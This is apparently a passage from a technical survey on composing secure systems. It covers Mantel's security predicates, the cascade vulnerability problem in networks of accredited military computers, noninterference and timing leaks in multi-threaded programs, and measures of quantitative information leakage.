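The six predicates do not cover every requirement either. *Characteristics of Basic Security Predicates*, a TU Darmstadt paper from Mantel's own research group, notes that applications have needed additional predicates and that there are no agreed criteria for what counts as one. The extensions Mantel lists include one for systems that deliberately release some secrets and another for encrypted messages, which an observer can see but not read. He also lists case studies on multi-threaded programs and on the privacy of location data in mobile networks.

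In *A Unifying Approach to the Security of Distributed and Multi-threaded Programs*, Mantel and Sabelfeld use the framework as an interface between programs and other parts of a system. An engineer can establish that a program is secure with methods designed for its programming language, then combine the result with what is known about the other components.

### Machine-checked proofs

Mantel published only sketches of his 2002 proofs. Grewe and colleagues rebuilt the framework in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They followed Mantel's thesis, which has 14 predicates. The additional ones combine the same perturbations with other rules for corrections, including a strict rule that allows none. The formalization contains step-by-step conditions for all 14 predicates and composition theorems for 11 of them.

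The check found one mistake, an incorrect step in the proof of the generalized zipping lemma. The lemma was correct, and Grewe and colleagues repaired the proof. An error in the lemma would have affected almost every composition result in the framework, so the check is strong evidence that the results hold for the model, though it does not show that a real system behaves like its model.

The checked version of the lemma also relaxes input totality. The 2002 paper requires BSI, while Bračevac and colleagues require BSIA and that a component always accept the confidential messages its partner may use for corrections. The component may refuse other inputs.

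By 2018, according to Grewe and colleagues, nobody had used the formalization in a case study as large as those for Bounded-Deducibility Security, a related Isabelle framework used to verify a conference management system and a social media platform. Bounded-Deducibility Security has no building blocks for assembling new properties, but it can specify exactly how much information a system may release.

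## Networks of accredited computers and the cascade problem

The theorems so far assume that every component behaves as its model describes. In the 1980s, the US officials who approved computers for secret work could not assume this, because an attacker might find a flaw in almost any system. They instead compared how hard a system would be to break with how much harm breaking it could do. These approvals can also fail when systems are connected, though for a different reason than the one McCullough identified.

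### Ratings and accreditation ranges

The Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, graded systems in classes of increasing strength: D, C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1. A companion volume, the DoD Computer Security Center's *Computer Security Requirements* (1985), specified which class a system needed. It rates data by sensitivity and users by clearance, on matching scales. The risk index is the rating of the most sensitive data on the system minus the rating of its least cleared user. Leaving aside data with special access categories, the minimum classes include these:

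| Most sensitive data | Least cleared user | Risk index | Class in an open environment | Class in a closed environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Confidential | 3 − 2 = 1 | B1 | B1 |
| Top Secret | Secret | 5 − 3 = 2 | B2 | B2 |
| Top Secret | Confidential | 5 − 2 = 3 | B3 | B2 |
| Top Secret | no clearance | 5 − 0 = 5 | none adequate | none adequate |

The step from Secret to Top Secret counts double because losing Top Secret data does more serious damage. For systems like these, an environment is closed if the application developers have at least a Secret clearance and controls on software changes keep malicious code out, and open otherwise.

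An official gave each system an accreditation range, the set of levels it could be trusted to keep apart and label correctly when it sent data elsewhere. The National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Network Interpretation* (1987) extended the Orange Book to networks. Its interconnection rule allows a system to send data only to a system whose range includes the data's level or a higher one. Administrators can check this rule one link at a time.

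### Top Secret data at the Confidential level

Suppose system X has class B2 and holds Top Secret and Secret data, and all its users have at least a Secret clearance. System Y has class B1 and holds Secret and Confidential data, and all its users have at least a Confidential clearance. Both systems are strong enough for their own data. A link that carries Secret data between them satisfies the interconnection rule. But an attacker could now do the following:

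1. Defeat the protection on X and relabel Top Secret data as Secret.
2. Send the data to Y over the link, like any other Secret data.
3. Defeat the protection on Y and relabel the data as Confidential.

In an open environment, a single system with Top Secret data and Confidential users would need class B3, but the attacker has crossed the same gap by defeating a B2 system and a B1 system. The National Computer Security Center calls this the cascading problem, and later authors also call it the cascade vulnerability problem. Here a cascade is an attack that crosses several systems, whereas earlier sections used the word for any connection in which one system feeds another. If both environments are closed, the link is acceptable because B2 is enough for the whole gap and X is already rated B2.

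Millen (1991) reports in *The Cascading Problem* that Stephen Walker and James Anderson each raised the concern about cascades at a Defense Department workshop in 1985. Some people objected that staff could always carry a tape between unconnected systems, and nobody had worried about cascades then. Millen replies that if staff carry tapes routinely, this could be a reason to worry about those systems too.

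McCullough's components leak while working exactly as specified, but only when messages pass in both directions. In the cascade problem, the attacker has to break both X and Y, and needs only a one-way link from X to Y.

The secrecy policy composes. Bistarelli, Foley and O'Sullivan point out in *A soft constraint-based approach to the cascade vulnerability problem* (2005) that permitted flows only go up in security level, so a chain of permitted flows is also permitted. But the judgement that the risk is acceptable does not carry over to the network, because officials made it for a smaller gap between security levels than the one the network creates.

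### Finding the dangerous paths

The simplest test compares accreditation ranges and ignores the links. A network meets the nesting condition if, for every two systems, the ranges either have no level in common or one contains the other. X and Y fail because they share Secret but each has a level that the other lacks. In *The cascading problem for interconnected networks*, Millen and Schwartz (1988) proved that the condition is sufficient to prevent cascades and sometimes necessary. It is not always necessary because X and Y would fail it even if nothing connected them. Millen and Schwartz also wrote a program to detect cascades.

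The original nesting condition works only if the levels form a single scale. Millen gives a counterexample with categories, which restrict data to people authorized for a particular subject. The first system holds Top Secret and Secret data in category A. The third holds Secret data in both A and B, and Secret and Confidential data in B alone. The middle system holds all of these levels, so every pair of ranges is either nested or disjoint.

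An attacker can downgrade Top Secret data in category A to Secret on the first system and pass it to the middle one. The data can legally move up there to the level for A and B together, because adding a category restricts it further. The third system receives it at that level, and the attacker downgrades it to Confidential in B alone. The middle system's strength doesn't matter because the attacker never has to defeat it. Leonard Monk's generalized nesting condition handles such cases by requiring that, for any two disjoint ranges, either one is entirely above the other or the two are entirely incomparable.

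An exact test must account for how the systems are linked. The National Computer Security Center required every path that could expose data to an insufficiently cleared user to include a downgrade inside a system strong enough for the full gap between the data's classification and the user's clearance. It also offered a rough procedure for checking a network, but its later *Trusted Network Interpretation Environments Guideline* warns that the procedure is believed to be safe only when every communication path is two-way.

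Millen turns the exact test into a shortest-path problem. The graph has one node for each level on each system. A system's penetration resistance is the largest risk index it is strong enough to support. In an open environment, this is 1 for B1, 2 for B2 and 3 for B3. An edge for moving data down within a system has a weight equal to that system's resistance. An edge for moving data up within a system, or across a link at the same level, has weight 0. The resistance of a path is the largest weight on it, and a path is a cascade if its resistance is less than the risk index between its first and last levels.

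For X and Y, number the nodes 1 (Top Secret on X), 2 (Secret on X), 3 (Secret on Y) and 4 (Confidential on Y). Let Pₖ(i, j) be the least resistance of any path from i to j whose intermediate stops are all among the first k nodes. The Floyd–Warshall algorithm, a standard method for shortest paths, allows one more stop at a time:

Pₖ(i, j) = min{Pₖ₋₁(i, j), max[Pₖ₋₁(i, k), Pₖ₋₁(k, j)]}.

At the start, the cost from 1 to 2 is 2, from 2 to 3 is 0, and from 3 to 4 is 1. There is no direct step from 1 to 3, 1 to 4 or 2 to 4, so those costs are infinite.

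- Allowing node 1 as a stop changes nothing.
- Allowing node 2 gives a path from 1 to 3 with resistance max(2, 0) = 2.
- Allowing node 3 gives a path from 1 to 4 with resistance max(2, 1) = 2, and one from 2 to 4 with resistance max(0, 1) = 1.
- Allowing node 4 does not improve any downward path.

It remains to compare each downward path with its risk index:

| Path | Least resistance | Risk index | Cascade? |
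|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret on X to Secret on X | 2 | 2 | no |
| Top Secret on X to Secret on Y | 2 | 2 | no |
| Top Secret on X to Confidential on Y | 2 | 3 | yes |
| Secret on X to Confidential on Y | 1 | 1 | no |
| Secret on Y to Confidential on Y | 1 | 1 | no |

Detecting a cascade vulnerability therefore takes little computation. Horton, Cooper and colleagues (1993) gave an algorithm whose running time grows as an³ for n computers and a levels. *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (Horton, 2000) reduced this to CD² + LD for levels on a single scale, where C is the number of computers, D the number of data classes and L the number of links. For a fixed set of levels, this running time grows in proportion to the size of the network.

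### A network cannot always count as one system

Administrators of a large network want to approve it in stages, checking a group of systems once and then treating the group as a single system. Millen shows that this is unsafe. If Z, a B3 system that holds all three levels, is linked to X at Secret, there is no cascade, because a path from Top Secret on X to Confidential on Z has to defeat Z, whose resistance of 3 is enough.

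Suppose officials now treat X and Z as one system with resistance 3 and a range from Top Secret to Confidential, then link Y to Z at Secret. The nesting condition holds for the combined system and Y, but an attacker can still downgrade Top Secret data to Secret on X, pass it through Z at Secret and downgrade it to Confidential on Y. Z only forwards the data, so the path has a resistance of 2, below the risk index of 3.

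Millen proves that officials can safely treat a network as one system if every multilevel system in it is strong enough for the network's whole range. In this example, X would need class B3 even though it holds only Top Secret and Secret data. The *Network Security Reference Guide*, a US guide to networks for classified information, requires separate accreditation for an interconnected network, although an addendum to the agreement between the approving officials may be enough.

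### Removing cascades

One remedy is to replace a system with a stronger one. In the original pair, raising either X or Y to B3 blocks the attack without changing what data either system holds. Administrators can also cut links or, in some networks, encrypt the traffic. If Y only forwards X's messages to a distant system, end-to-end encryption prevents Y from reading them. Encryption does not help when X and Y have to exchange readable Secret data.

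Encryption can also hide a cascade from the analyst. Millen considers a network in which X and Y communicate through two encryption devices. The devices deliver readable Secret data to Y by design, so an attacker does not need to defeat them. But if the analyst models the devices as very strong systems between X and Y, every path from X to Y seems to require defeating one. To avoid this error, the analyst has to model X and Y as directly linked.

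Choosing the cheapest set of changes is much harder than finding a cascade. Horton and colleagues proved that deciding whether all cascades can be removed within a given budget is NP-complete under restrictive conditions, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The general problem includes the restricted one, so it is at least as hard. Gong and Qian (1993), in *The Complexity and Composability of Secure Interoperation*, found that most problems of connecting secure systems optimally are NP-complete even with very simple access rules. *The Cascade Vulnerability problem* proposes simulated annealing, a randomized search that can find good solutions but doesn't guarantee the best one.

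Bistarelli and colleagues begin by finding every cascading path, whereas earlier methods found only one at a time. They use soft constraints, which assign a value to each combination of choices instead of just allowing or forbidding it. For a network of n systems, 2n variables describe a path by recording the levels at which data enters and leaves each system. A constraint within a system assigns 0 to a permitted flow, the system's strength to a downgrade and infinity to an impossible flow. A constraint between systems assigns 0 to an existing link and infinity to a missing one. The value of a path is the maximum of these values, and a further constraint keeps only paths whose value is lower than their risk.

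Their example has systems like X, Y and Z, and a fourth, W, that holds only Secret data. Two routes lead from Top Secret on X to Confidential on Y:

- Through Z: the data reaches Z at Top Secret, and the attacker downgrades it to Secret there and to Confidential on Y. The cost is max(3, 1) = 3, which matches the risk index, so this route is safe.
- Through W: the attacker downgrades the data on X, sends it through W at Secret and downgrades it again on Y. The cost is max(2, 0, 1) = 2, so this route is a cascade.

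Cutting either of W's links removes the cascade. Until someone does, Top Secret data on Z may also be at risk, despite Z's B3 rating. If the link between X and Z works both ways, Z can legitimately send the data to X, and the attacker can continue from there without defeating Z.

When a network has many cascades, it is enough to break those that contain no shorter cascade, which can be done by cutting any one link in each. Bistarelli and colleagues give an example with links L₁ to L₅ and four such cascades: L₁L₂, L₂L₃, L₃L₄ and L₄L₅. Cutting L₂ and L₄ breaks all four. Their procedure first cuts the links that occur in the most remaining cascades, then restores any that it did not need to cut. Depending on how it resolves ties, it may finish with L₂, L₃ and L₅ cut. Restoring any one of these three links would restore a cascade, even though cutting two links would have been enough.

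Their abstract describes this as breaking "a minimal number of system links" in polynomial time. The set of cuts is minimal only in that each cut is necessary given the others. Finding the smallest possible number of cuts is still NP-complete. The polynomial time also excludes the first stage, finding all the cascading paths, which they acknowledge is NP-hard. Their method does give administrators more information about a network's weaknesses.

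### Whether two systems are harder to defeat than one

All these methods assume that a path is only as hard to attack as the strongest system whose protection the attacker must defeat. This may seem too pessimistic, because moving data from X to Y requires a flaw in each system and cooperating malicious software on both. The *Trusted Network Interpretation Environments Guideline* cites an argument by T. M. P. Lee that two B2 systems with independent flaws resist a cascade about as well as one B3 system, or better.

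But Lee warned that independence is hard to demonstrate in practice. Two systems may run the same operating system, or separate versions of the same flawed design. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of being able to break each system. If the flaws are independent, the chance of being able to break both is 1%. If the systems are identical and share every flaw, it is 10%, and the second system adds no protection. Even a 2.5% chance of a flaw in shared code, with independent flaws accounting for the rest of each system's 10%, raises the chance of being able to break both from 1% to about 3%. The attacker also doesn't need physical access to both systems, since viruses can carry malicious software from one to the other.

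Using the maximum can also be justified when the systems share no flaws. Bistarelli and colleagues treat a rating as the ability an attacker needs, so anyone who can defeat a B2 system can also defeat a B1 system. On that reading, attacking both X and Y is no harder than attacking X alone.

Whether the cascade problem exists depends on the rule for combining resistances. If analysts added them, the path through X and Y would score 2 + 1 = 3, exactly the required amount. On a single scale of levels, no path would count as a cascade, because the risk indices of the separate downgrades always add up to at least the index of the whole drop. But the ratings only rank systems by strength. They don't imply that defeating a B1 system and a B2 system takes as much effort as defeating a B3 system.

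The National Computer Security Center allowed officials to disregard a possible cascade if they could show that coordinated attacks were unlikely, for instance because the systems shared no software or users. Officials had to compare the systems to establish this, because a rating does not show what a system shares with others.

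## Programs with several threads

A program with several threads is also a composition of systems. Threads are parts of a program that run concurrently. They usually communicate through shared variables, which any thread may read or change, and a scheduler determines which thread runs next. Here, high variables hold secrets, and the low observer sees the final values of low variables. Two threads that are each secure when run alone can still reveal a secret when run together.

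### A race that copies a secret

Russo and Sabelfeld (2006), in *Securing Interaction between Threads and the Scheduler*, give an example with a secret bit h and a public variable l:

- Thread 1 tests h. If h is 1, it runs 100 idle steps. It then sets l to 1.
- Thread 2 runs 50 idle steps and then sets l to 0.

When run alone, thread 1 always ends with l = 1 and thread 2 always ends with l = 0. Suppose a round-robin scheduler runs them in turn, one step at a time, with the test of h counting as one step.

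| Secret h | Thread 1 sets l to 1 | Thread 2 sets l to 0 | Final l |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | on its 2nd turn | on its 51st turn | 0 |
| 1 | on its 102nd turn | on its 51st turn | 1 |

The final value of l equals the secret, although no instruction copies h into l. The secret changes how long thread 1 takes, and this determines which thread sets l last. Researchers call this an internal timing channel. The observer doesn't need a clock because the time difference determines the final value of l.

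Whether the program leaks depends on the scheduler. Real schedulers usually let a thread run for many steps before switching to another. If thread 1 goes first, the program leaks with turns of any length up to 101 steps. With longer turns, thread 1 always finishes first and l always ends as 0. If the scheduler picks either thread with equal probability before every step, l matches the secret in more than 99.99% of runs.

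Larger secrets can leak in the same way. In *CommCSL*, Eilers, Dardinier and Müller (2022) describe a thread that counts to a secret number while another counts to 100. A round-robin scheduler reveals whether the secret is greater than 100. A random scheduler with known probabilities reveals the whole number over many runs.

Now suppose the scheduler may choose any thread at every step. Both final values of l are then possible whatever the secret is, so the program satisfies possibilistic noninterference, which requires that secrets not affect the set of possible final public values. Fixing a scheduler removes traces and can break this property, just as refinement can break GNI. Smith and Volpano (1999) make this point in *Confinement Properties for Multi-Threaded Programs* with a program much like the one above.

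Programmers usually prevent races with locks, which only one thread can hold at a time, but locks don't solve this problem. Suppose each turn lasts 70 steps and each thread needs the lock to set l. Thread 1 also holds the lock during its test and idle steps, then releases it before taking it again to set l. If h is 1, thread 1 still holds the lock when its first turn ends. Thread 2 finishes its idle steps and queues for the lock. When thread 1 releases it, thread 2 gets the lock and sets l first, so thread 1 sets l last. If h is 0, thread 1 finishes within its first turn, and thread 2 sets l last. In both cases, the final value of l still equals h. Russo and Sabelfeld use a similar example to argue that the scheduler has to help prevent the leak.

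### Typing rules

A type system for security is a set of rules that a compiler can check by reading the program. For programs with one thread, two rules are enough to keep secrets from affecting the final values of public variables. The program may not assign a secret to a public variable, and it may not assign anything to a public variable inside a branch or loop that a secret controls.

Smith's *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* describes a program with three threads that obeys both rules and still copies an entire secret number under any fair scheduler, meaning one that keeps giving every thread a turn. One thread sets a bit of the public result to 1, and another sets it to 0. The third thread reads the corresponding secret bit and uses it to choose which of them goes first, and the value set second remains. Each of the first two threads waits for its signal in an empty loop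 controlled by a secret variable. The rules for a single thread allow this because the loop doesn't assign to any public variable.

Smith and Volpano therefore tightened the rules in *Secure information flow in a multi-threaded imperative language* (1998). A secret may not control a "while" loop, and it may control an "if" only when the branches contain no "while" loops or public assignments. Programs that follow these rules satisfy possibilistic noninterference, provided the scheduler is purely nondeterministic. The two-thread example passes because its idle steps are a fixed list of instructions. Smith and Volpano knew that such a scheduler is hard to build, and gave a stricter type system for round-robin scheduling.

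Volpano and Smith, in *Probabilistic Noninterference in a Concurrent Language*, deal with schedulers that choose threads at random. Their example shows how a small delay can leak information. One thread sets a public variable to 1, but first runs two extra idle steps if the secret is 1. The other thread runs one idle step and sets the variable to 0. The variable ends as 1 with probability 1/2 if the secret is 0, and with probability 13/16 if it is 1.

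Their solution is a command called *protect*, which makes the scheduler treat a block of instructions as one step. Every "if" that a secret controls must be inside such a block. In the two-thread example, the test and the idle steps then take one turn together, so thread 1 always sets l on its second turn and the result is always 0. Protected blocks may not contain "while" loops, because a loop that never ended would freeze every other thread. Russo and Sabelfeld object that ordinary programming languages have no such command and that it isn't obvious how to implement it (the lock example above is one attempt that fails).

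The ban on loops that depend on secrets also makes it hard to write useful programs. Smith later allowed such loops as long as the same thread does not assign to a public variable afterwards, and Boudol and Castellani independently developed almost the same system. This rule rejects thread 1 because the assignment to l follows a delay that depends on h. Smith's system accepts a version in which both branches take exactly 100 idle steps, because thread 1 then sets l on its 102nd turn whatever the secret is.

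Smith's guarantee assumes that the scheduler chooses among all live threads with equal probability. Russo and Sabelfeld give an example in which a different scheduler can leak secret information. One thread sets l to 0, another sets it to 1, and a third starts an additional thread only if h is positive. The rules Smith suggested for starting threads would accept this program. But a scheduler whose choice of the next thread depends on how many threads there are can reveal whether h is positive through the order of the two assignments.

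Russo and Sabelfeld instead give programs two commands, *hide* and *unhide*. After a thread hides, the scheduler does not run any thread that might make a public assignment until the hidden thread unhides. If thread 1 hides before testing h and unhides after its idle steps, thread 2 does not run in the meantime, so the delay cannot affect the order of the assignments. The program is then secure under every scheduler that follows their rules and does not itself leak. They adapted an existing thread library to support the two commands. The guarantee covers only runs that finish, and a hidden loop that never ends would stop all the public threads.

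### Strong security

Sabelfeld and Sands (2000), in *Probabilistic Noninterference for Multi-threaded Programs*, looked for a property that would hold under any scheduler and could be checked one thread at a time. Their property, known as strong security, compares two runs of a program step by step. Write m₁ =ₗ m₂ if the memories m₁ and m₂ have the same public values. A strong low-bisimulation is a symmetric relation R between lists of threads of equal length. If C₁…Cₙ R D₁…Dₙ, the following must hold for every i and for all memories m₁ =ₗ m₂:

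If Cᵢ can take a step that changes m₁ to m₁′ and leaves the threads C′ to run, then Dᵢ can take a step that changes m₂ to m₂′ and leaves D′ to run, with m₁′ =ₗ m₂′ and C′ R D′.

A program is strongly secure if some such relation relates it to itself. At every step, the condition must hold for all pairs of memories with equal public values. Other threads may therefore change the shared variables in any way between steps, as long as they do not put secrets into public ones, so strongly secure threads remain secure when they run together. Both lists must have the same length so that secrets cannot influence the scheduler through the number of threads.

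Thread 1 fails the test. After it tests h, its next step is to idle if h is 1 and to assign to l if h is 0. If l was 0 in both runs, it is now 1 in only one of them. The version with 100 idle steps in each branch passes. Later work showed that strong security is the weakest compositional property of its kind that guarantees security under every scheduler.

To be composable, the test must again reject some harmless programs. A thread that sets h to 0 and then copies h into l reveals nothing by itself, but it is not strongly secure because another thread could put a secret into h between the two steps. The test rejects the thread even in a program where no other thread uses h.

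The guarantee also depends on measuring time in steps, but real instructions take different amounts of time. Smith describes a program, adapted from an earlier one by Agat, that appears to do the same amount of work whatever the secret is. On a server with a small data cache, it took twice as long when the secret was 0, because it then had to hold two arrays in the cache alternately instead of just one. A scheduler that switches threads after a fixed time, rather than a fixed number of steps, could turn this difference into a leak. Eilers and colleagues point out that ruling out every such difference requires hardware details that manufacturers usually don't disclose.

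### How strong security relates to GNI

GNI concerns whether a secret event could have happened, while strong security concerns whether the value of a secret variable makes a difference. Mantel and Sabelfeld (2002), in *A Unifying Approach to the Security of Distributed and Multi-Threaded Programs*, connect the two by translating programs into systems of traces. Secrets can enter a translated program only through events that set high variables, so those are the confidential events. The observer sees the events that set or read low variables, and sees each time the scheduler starts a thread or gets control back.

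They prove that a program is strongly secure exactly when its translation satisfies two of Mantel's basic security predicates, BSD and BSI, which together amount to GNI. The two-thread program fails this test, although it passes when the observer sees only the final value of l. Suppose l and h both start at 0, thread 1 runs two steps, and l is then 1. If we insert an initial event that sets h to 1, thread 1 is still idle after two steps and l is still 0. No correction can repair this, because the observer would notice any extra step.

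Mantel and Sabelfeld then extend the language so that programs with separate memories can send each other messages. For these programs too, the language-based definition matches a trace property, and that property still holds when the programs are connected. If every thread is secure, the distributed system is secure. This theorem applies only to programs of this kind, so it does not contradict the examples in which GNI fails under feedback.

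### Promises about shared variables

Strong security has to allow for every thread that might run alongside the one being checked, including threads that no sensible programmer would write. *Assumptions and Guarantees for Compositional Noninterference* (Mantel, Sands and Sudbrock, 2011) gives the example of a thread that sets a variable *debug* to false and then, if *debug* is true, adds a secret to a public log. The secret reaches the log only if another thread changes *debug* between the two steps. In practice, programmers agree on which thread may use a variable and when, and the paper's method takes this agreement into account.

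At each point in its run, a thread may assume that no other thread reads a given variable, or that no other thread writes to it. It may also give the matching guarantees, that it does not itself read the variable or does not write to it at that point. With these assumptions, the security test considers only the changes between steps that the no-write assumptions allow. It also does not require two runs to agree on a public variable while the thread assumes that no other thread reads it.

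One of their examples is part of a server that answers requests for data. A worker thread places each answer in a shared buffer, which counts as public, before sending it. Only local users may receive secret data. The worker takes a lock and assumes that no other thread reads the buffer or changes the sender's address, the request or the result of the authorization check. Suppose a local user asks for the secret data, which is *red* in one run and *blue* in another:

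| Worker's step | Buffer in the first run | Buffer in the second run | May they differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| takes the lock and starts its assumptions | empty | empty | yes |
| checks the request and copies the data | red | blue | yes |
| sends the data to the local user | red | blue | yes |
| clears the buffer | empty | empty | yes |
| ends its assumptions and releases the lock | empty | empty | no |

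The worker passes because the buffer is the same in both runs by the time other threads may read it. If the worker released the lock before clearing the buffer, it would fail. When a request for secret data comes from outside, the worker puts an error message in the buffer in both runs.

The assumption about the sender's address is just as important. Without it, another thread could change the address from local to outside after the worker had copied the secret data, and the worker would then send the data to the outsider.

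Now suppose someone adds a monitoring thread that copies the buffer to a public screen without taking the lock. This thread is secure by itself, since it only copies one public variable to another. But it cannot guarantee that it will not access the buffer while the worker is using it. Under the composition theorem, the whole program is secure if each thread passes its own test and keeps its guarantees, and if every assumption a thread makes matches a guarantee from every other thread.

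Checking the promises requires some knowledge of the whole program, but standard methods can determine which thread uses what. The security test still compares runs one step at a time, so it rejects thread 1 from the two-thread example. *A Formalization of Assumptions and Guarantees for Compositional Noninterference* (Grewe, Mantel and Schoepe, 2014) rebuilds the method in the proof checker Isabelle.

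### Secrecy that depends on a value

In many programs, a variable is secret only some of the time. For example, a keyboard buffer might serve a classified network and a public one, with a switch that shows which one the user is typing into. Toby Murray and colleagues extended the 2011 method to such cases in *Compositional Verification and Refinement of Concurrent Value-Dependent Noninterference* (2016). The analyst has to check that no thread sets the switch to public while secret keystrokes are still in the buffer, and that no thread changes the switch while another thread is relying on its setting.

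Their next system, COVERN (2018), is a logic for proving such programs secure when threads share memory. Murray and colleagues used it to verify a model of the security-critical software in the Cross Domain Desktop Compositor, a device that lets one person work with networks of different classifications on the same screen, and checked the proof with the Isabelle proof assistant. Follow-up work proved that a compiler preserves this kind of security when it translates programs into a simple assembly language.

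SecCSL, by Gidon Ernst and Toby Murray (2019), builds on concurrent separation logic, in which each thread owns certain parts of memory and the proof rules do not let it access any others. Locks pass ownership from one thread to another. While a thread owns a buffer, no other thread can read or write it, so the promises of the 2011 method follow from the ownership rules. SecCSL adds statements about which values the observer may know, and it can handle programs that use pointers, which refer to places in memory. An accompanying tool checks programs in a subset of C.

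*Formal Verification of Language-Based Concurrent Noninterference* (Popescu, Hölzl and Nipkow, 2013) uses Isabelle to compare many versions of noninterference for parallel programs, weighing the strength of each guarantee against the restrictions it places on the program. A companion paper, *Noninterfering Schedulers* (Popescu, Hölzl and Nipkow, 2013), proves that possibilistic security implies probabilistic security when the scheduler does not leak. This result requires a possibilistic test stricter than comparing final values, because the two-thread program passes the final-value test but leaks even when the scheduler chooses between threads by coin toss.

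Research on these logics continues. *Hyper Separation Logic (extended version)* (2026) combines separation logic with hyperproperties, which include noninterference. *Violet* (2026) presents a logical framework for information security based on possibilistic conditional independence. Two quantities are independent in the possibilistic sense if every possible value of one can occur with every possible value of the other. The compact form of GNI requires the low view and the high inputs to be independent in this sense.

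### Updates that can happen in any order

Eilers and colleagues avoid the problem of timing. Their logic, CommCSL, allows secrets to affect the order in which threads change a shared variable, as long as the order does not affect the result. If thread 1 adds 3 to l and thread 2 adds 4, l increases by 7 whichever goes first. Thread 1 can then run any number of idle steps without changing the result. CommCSL accepts this program but rejects the original one, in which the result depends on the order of the two assignments.

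In its basic form, the method requires four things of any data that several threads change:

1. The data contains no secrets at the start.
2. Secrets do not affect whether, or how often, a thread changes it.
3. The changes do not put secrets into it.
4. Changes by different threads give the same result in either order.

Two runs with the same public inputs then make the same changes to the same starting data, perhaps in a different order, so they end with the same data. The proof doesn't depend on how long anything takes, so it is valid on hardware with caches and other sources of delay.

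Few operations on ordinary data structures meet the fourth condition. Suppose two threads record the addresses of households that should receive an advertisement, with a secret reason for each. If both record the same address, the later reason replaces the earlier one, so the final records may reveal which thread was faster. But the program publishes only a sorted list of addresses, which is the same whichever thread goes first. CommCSL therefore lets the programmer specify which view of the data will become public, and requires only that view to be the same in either order, so the reasons may remain secret.

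The guarantee covers the data only after all the threads have finished changing it. A thread that reads the running total of l halfway through must treat it as secret, since its value depends on which thread was faster. An observer who can time the program may also learn something from how long it runs, and preventing this requires separate protection. Eilers and colleagues proved the logic sound in Isabelle and built HyperViper, an automatic tool that uses it.

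An older approach, low-view determinism, treats a program as secure if its public behaviour is always the same for the same public inputs. A scheduler then cannot introduce a leak by removing traces. But as Russo and Sabelfeld point out, the condition rejects any program in which two threads race to set a public variable, even if the program contains no secrets. It is also not composable, because adding a thread with public assignments can make a program that met the condition fail it.

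### When the arrival of a message is secret

Programs that exchange messages as they run can leak secrets through more than the final values of their variables. Many earlier definitions of security assumed that the environment always has another input ready. Willard Rafnsson, Daniel Hedin and Andrei Sabelfeld drop this assumption in *Securing Interactive Programs* (2012), because it hides leaks about whether a message arrived. For example, a program might wait for a secret message, ignore its contents and then print a public 1. The 1 reveals that the message arrived, but a definition that assumes a message always arrives misses this leak, because under that assumption the program always prints 1.

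With several threads, such leaks can reveal whole secrets. Suppose there are two secret channels, A and B:

- The sender sends an empty message on A if a secret bit is 1, and on B if it is 0.
- The first receiver waits for a message on A and prints a public 1.
- The second receiver waits for a message on B and prints a public 0.

The sender produces no public output, and each receiver always prints the same digit if messages always arrive. When they run together, they print the secret bit, even though every message is empty.

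Rafnsson, Hedin and Sabelfeld give each channel two security levels, one for the contents of its messages and one for their presence. For example, an encrypted letter has secret contents, but anyone watching the mailbox can see that it has arrived. If the presence of messages on A and B is public, the sender is insecure because it uses a secret to decide where to send. If their presence is secret, the receivers are insecure because they print something public after waiting for a message. Either way, testing each thread separately finds the fault. The researchers prove that programs secure in this sense remain secure when run in parallel.

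Many practical tools enforce progress-insensitive noninterference, a weaker condition that ignores leaks that occur because a program stops making progress. Each receiver satisfies this condition even if the presence of messages is secret, since the secret can only keep it waiting. *Compositional Information-Flow Security for Interactive Systems* (Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, 2014) shows that the condition can fail when programs run in parallel under a fair scheduler. When the two receivers run together, each value of the secret keeps one waiting but lets the other print, so the secret determines which digit appears in the public output, not just whether one appears. Parallel composition preserves the stricter condition, which also forbids leaks through progress.

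Operating systems can leak the presence of messages too. *Event-based Compositional Reasoning of Information-Flow Security for Concurrent Systems* (Zhao, Sanán and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for checking kernels that run on several processor cores at once. An engineer states how each operation may change the shared state and what it relies on other operations not to do, then checks each operation separately. This matters because a second core can read the kernel's state while an operation on the first is unfinished.

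*Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* describes a leak of this kind. When a thread tries to send a message, the kernel adds one to a counter of attempts for the intended receiver. It then checks whether the security policy allows the message, and subtracts one if the policy forbids it. After a forbidden attempt, the counter returns to its original value, so a check that compares only the states before and after the operation misses the leak. But the receiver, running on another core, can observe the counter rise and fall and learn that a thread tried to send it a message.

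A second leak runs from receiver to sender. The kernel notifies the sender when the receiver's queue is full, so the receiver can signal by emptying its queue or leaving it full, even if the policy forbids it to send anything back. Both leaks were already known in the single-core version of ARINC 653, a standard for operating systems that keep programs apart, and the new analysis found them in the multicore version as well. The corrected design checks the policy before it changes anything and silently discards messages that do not fit in the queue. An Isabelle proof shows that this design is secure, assuming that secrets never influence which thread runs next and that nobody observes timing. The proof therefore does not cover races like the one between the first two threads.

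## How leakage bounds and differential privacy add up

Almost every useful system leaks something. A login screen that rejects a password reveals that the secret is not the word just typed, which is enough to violate GNI. Engineers can measure leaks instead of forbidding them, but the leakage of connected components is not always the sum of their separate leaks. Each counting machine can leak nothing by itself while the pair leaks a full bit per run. Adding leaks is valid under certain conditions, and the definition of differential privacy includes most of them.

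### Measuring a leak

*On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2016) defines a channel as a finite set of secrets, a finite set of outputs and a matrix C, where C[x, y] is the probability of output y when the secret is x. The prior, π, is a probability distribution over the secrets that represents the observer's beliefs before seeing any output.

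*Composable Bounds on Information Flow from Distribution Differences* (Ando and Guttman, 2015) uses David Chaum's dining cryptographers to illustrate why probabilities matter. Three cryptographers want to know whether one of them or their boss paid for dinner, without revealing which cryptographer paid if one did. Each pair flips a coin that the third person cannot see. Each cryptographer then announces whether the two coins they saw differ, except that a cryptographer who paid announces the opposite.

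Suppose A did not pay but learns that B or C did. Let s be 1 if B paid and 0 if C paid, and let r be the coin that B and C share. After allowing for the coins she can see, A is left with the bit s ⊕ r, where ⊕ is exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. If the coin is fair, A learns nothing about s from this bit. If the coin gives 0 nine times out of ten, the bit equals s nine times out of ten. Even then, a possibilistic test finds no leak, because both B and C remain possible payers.

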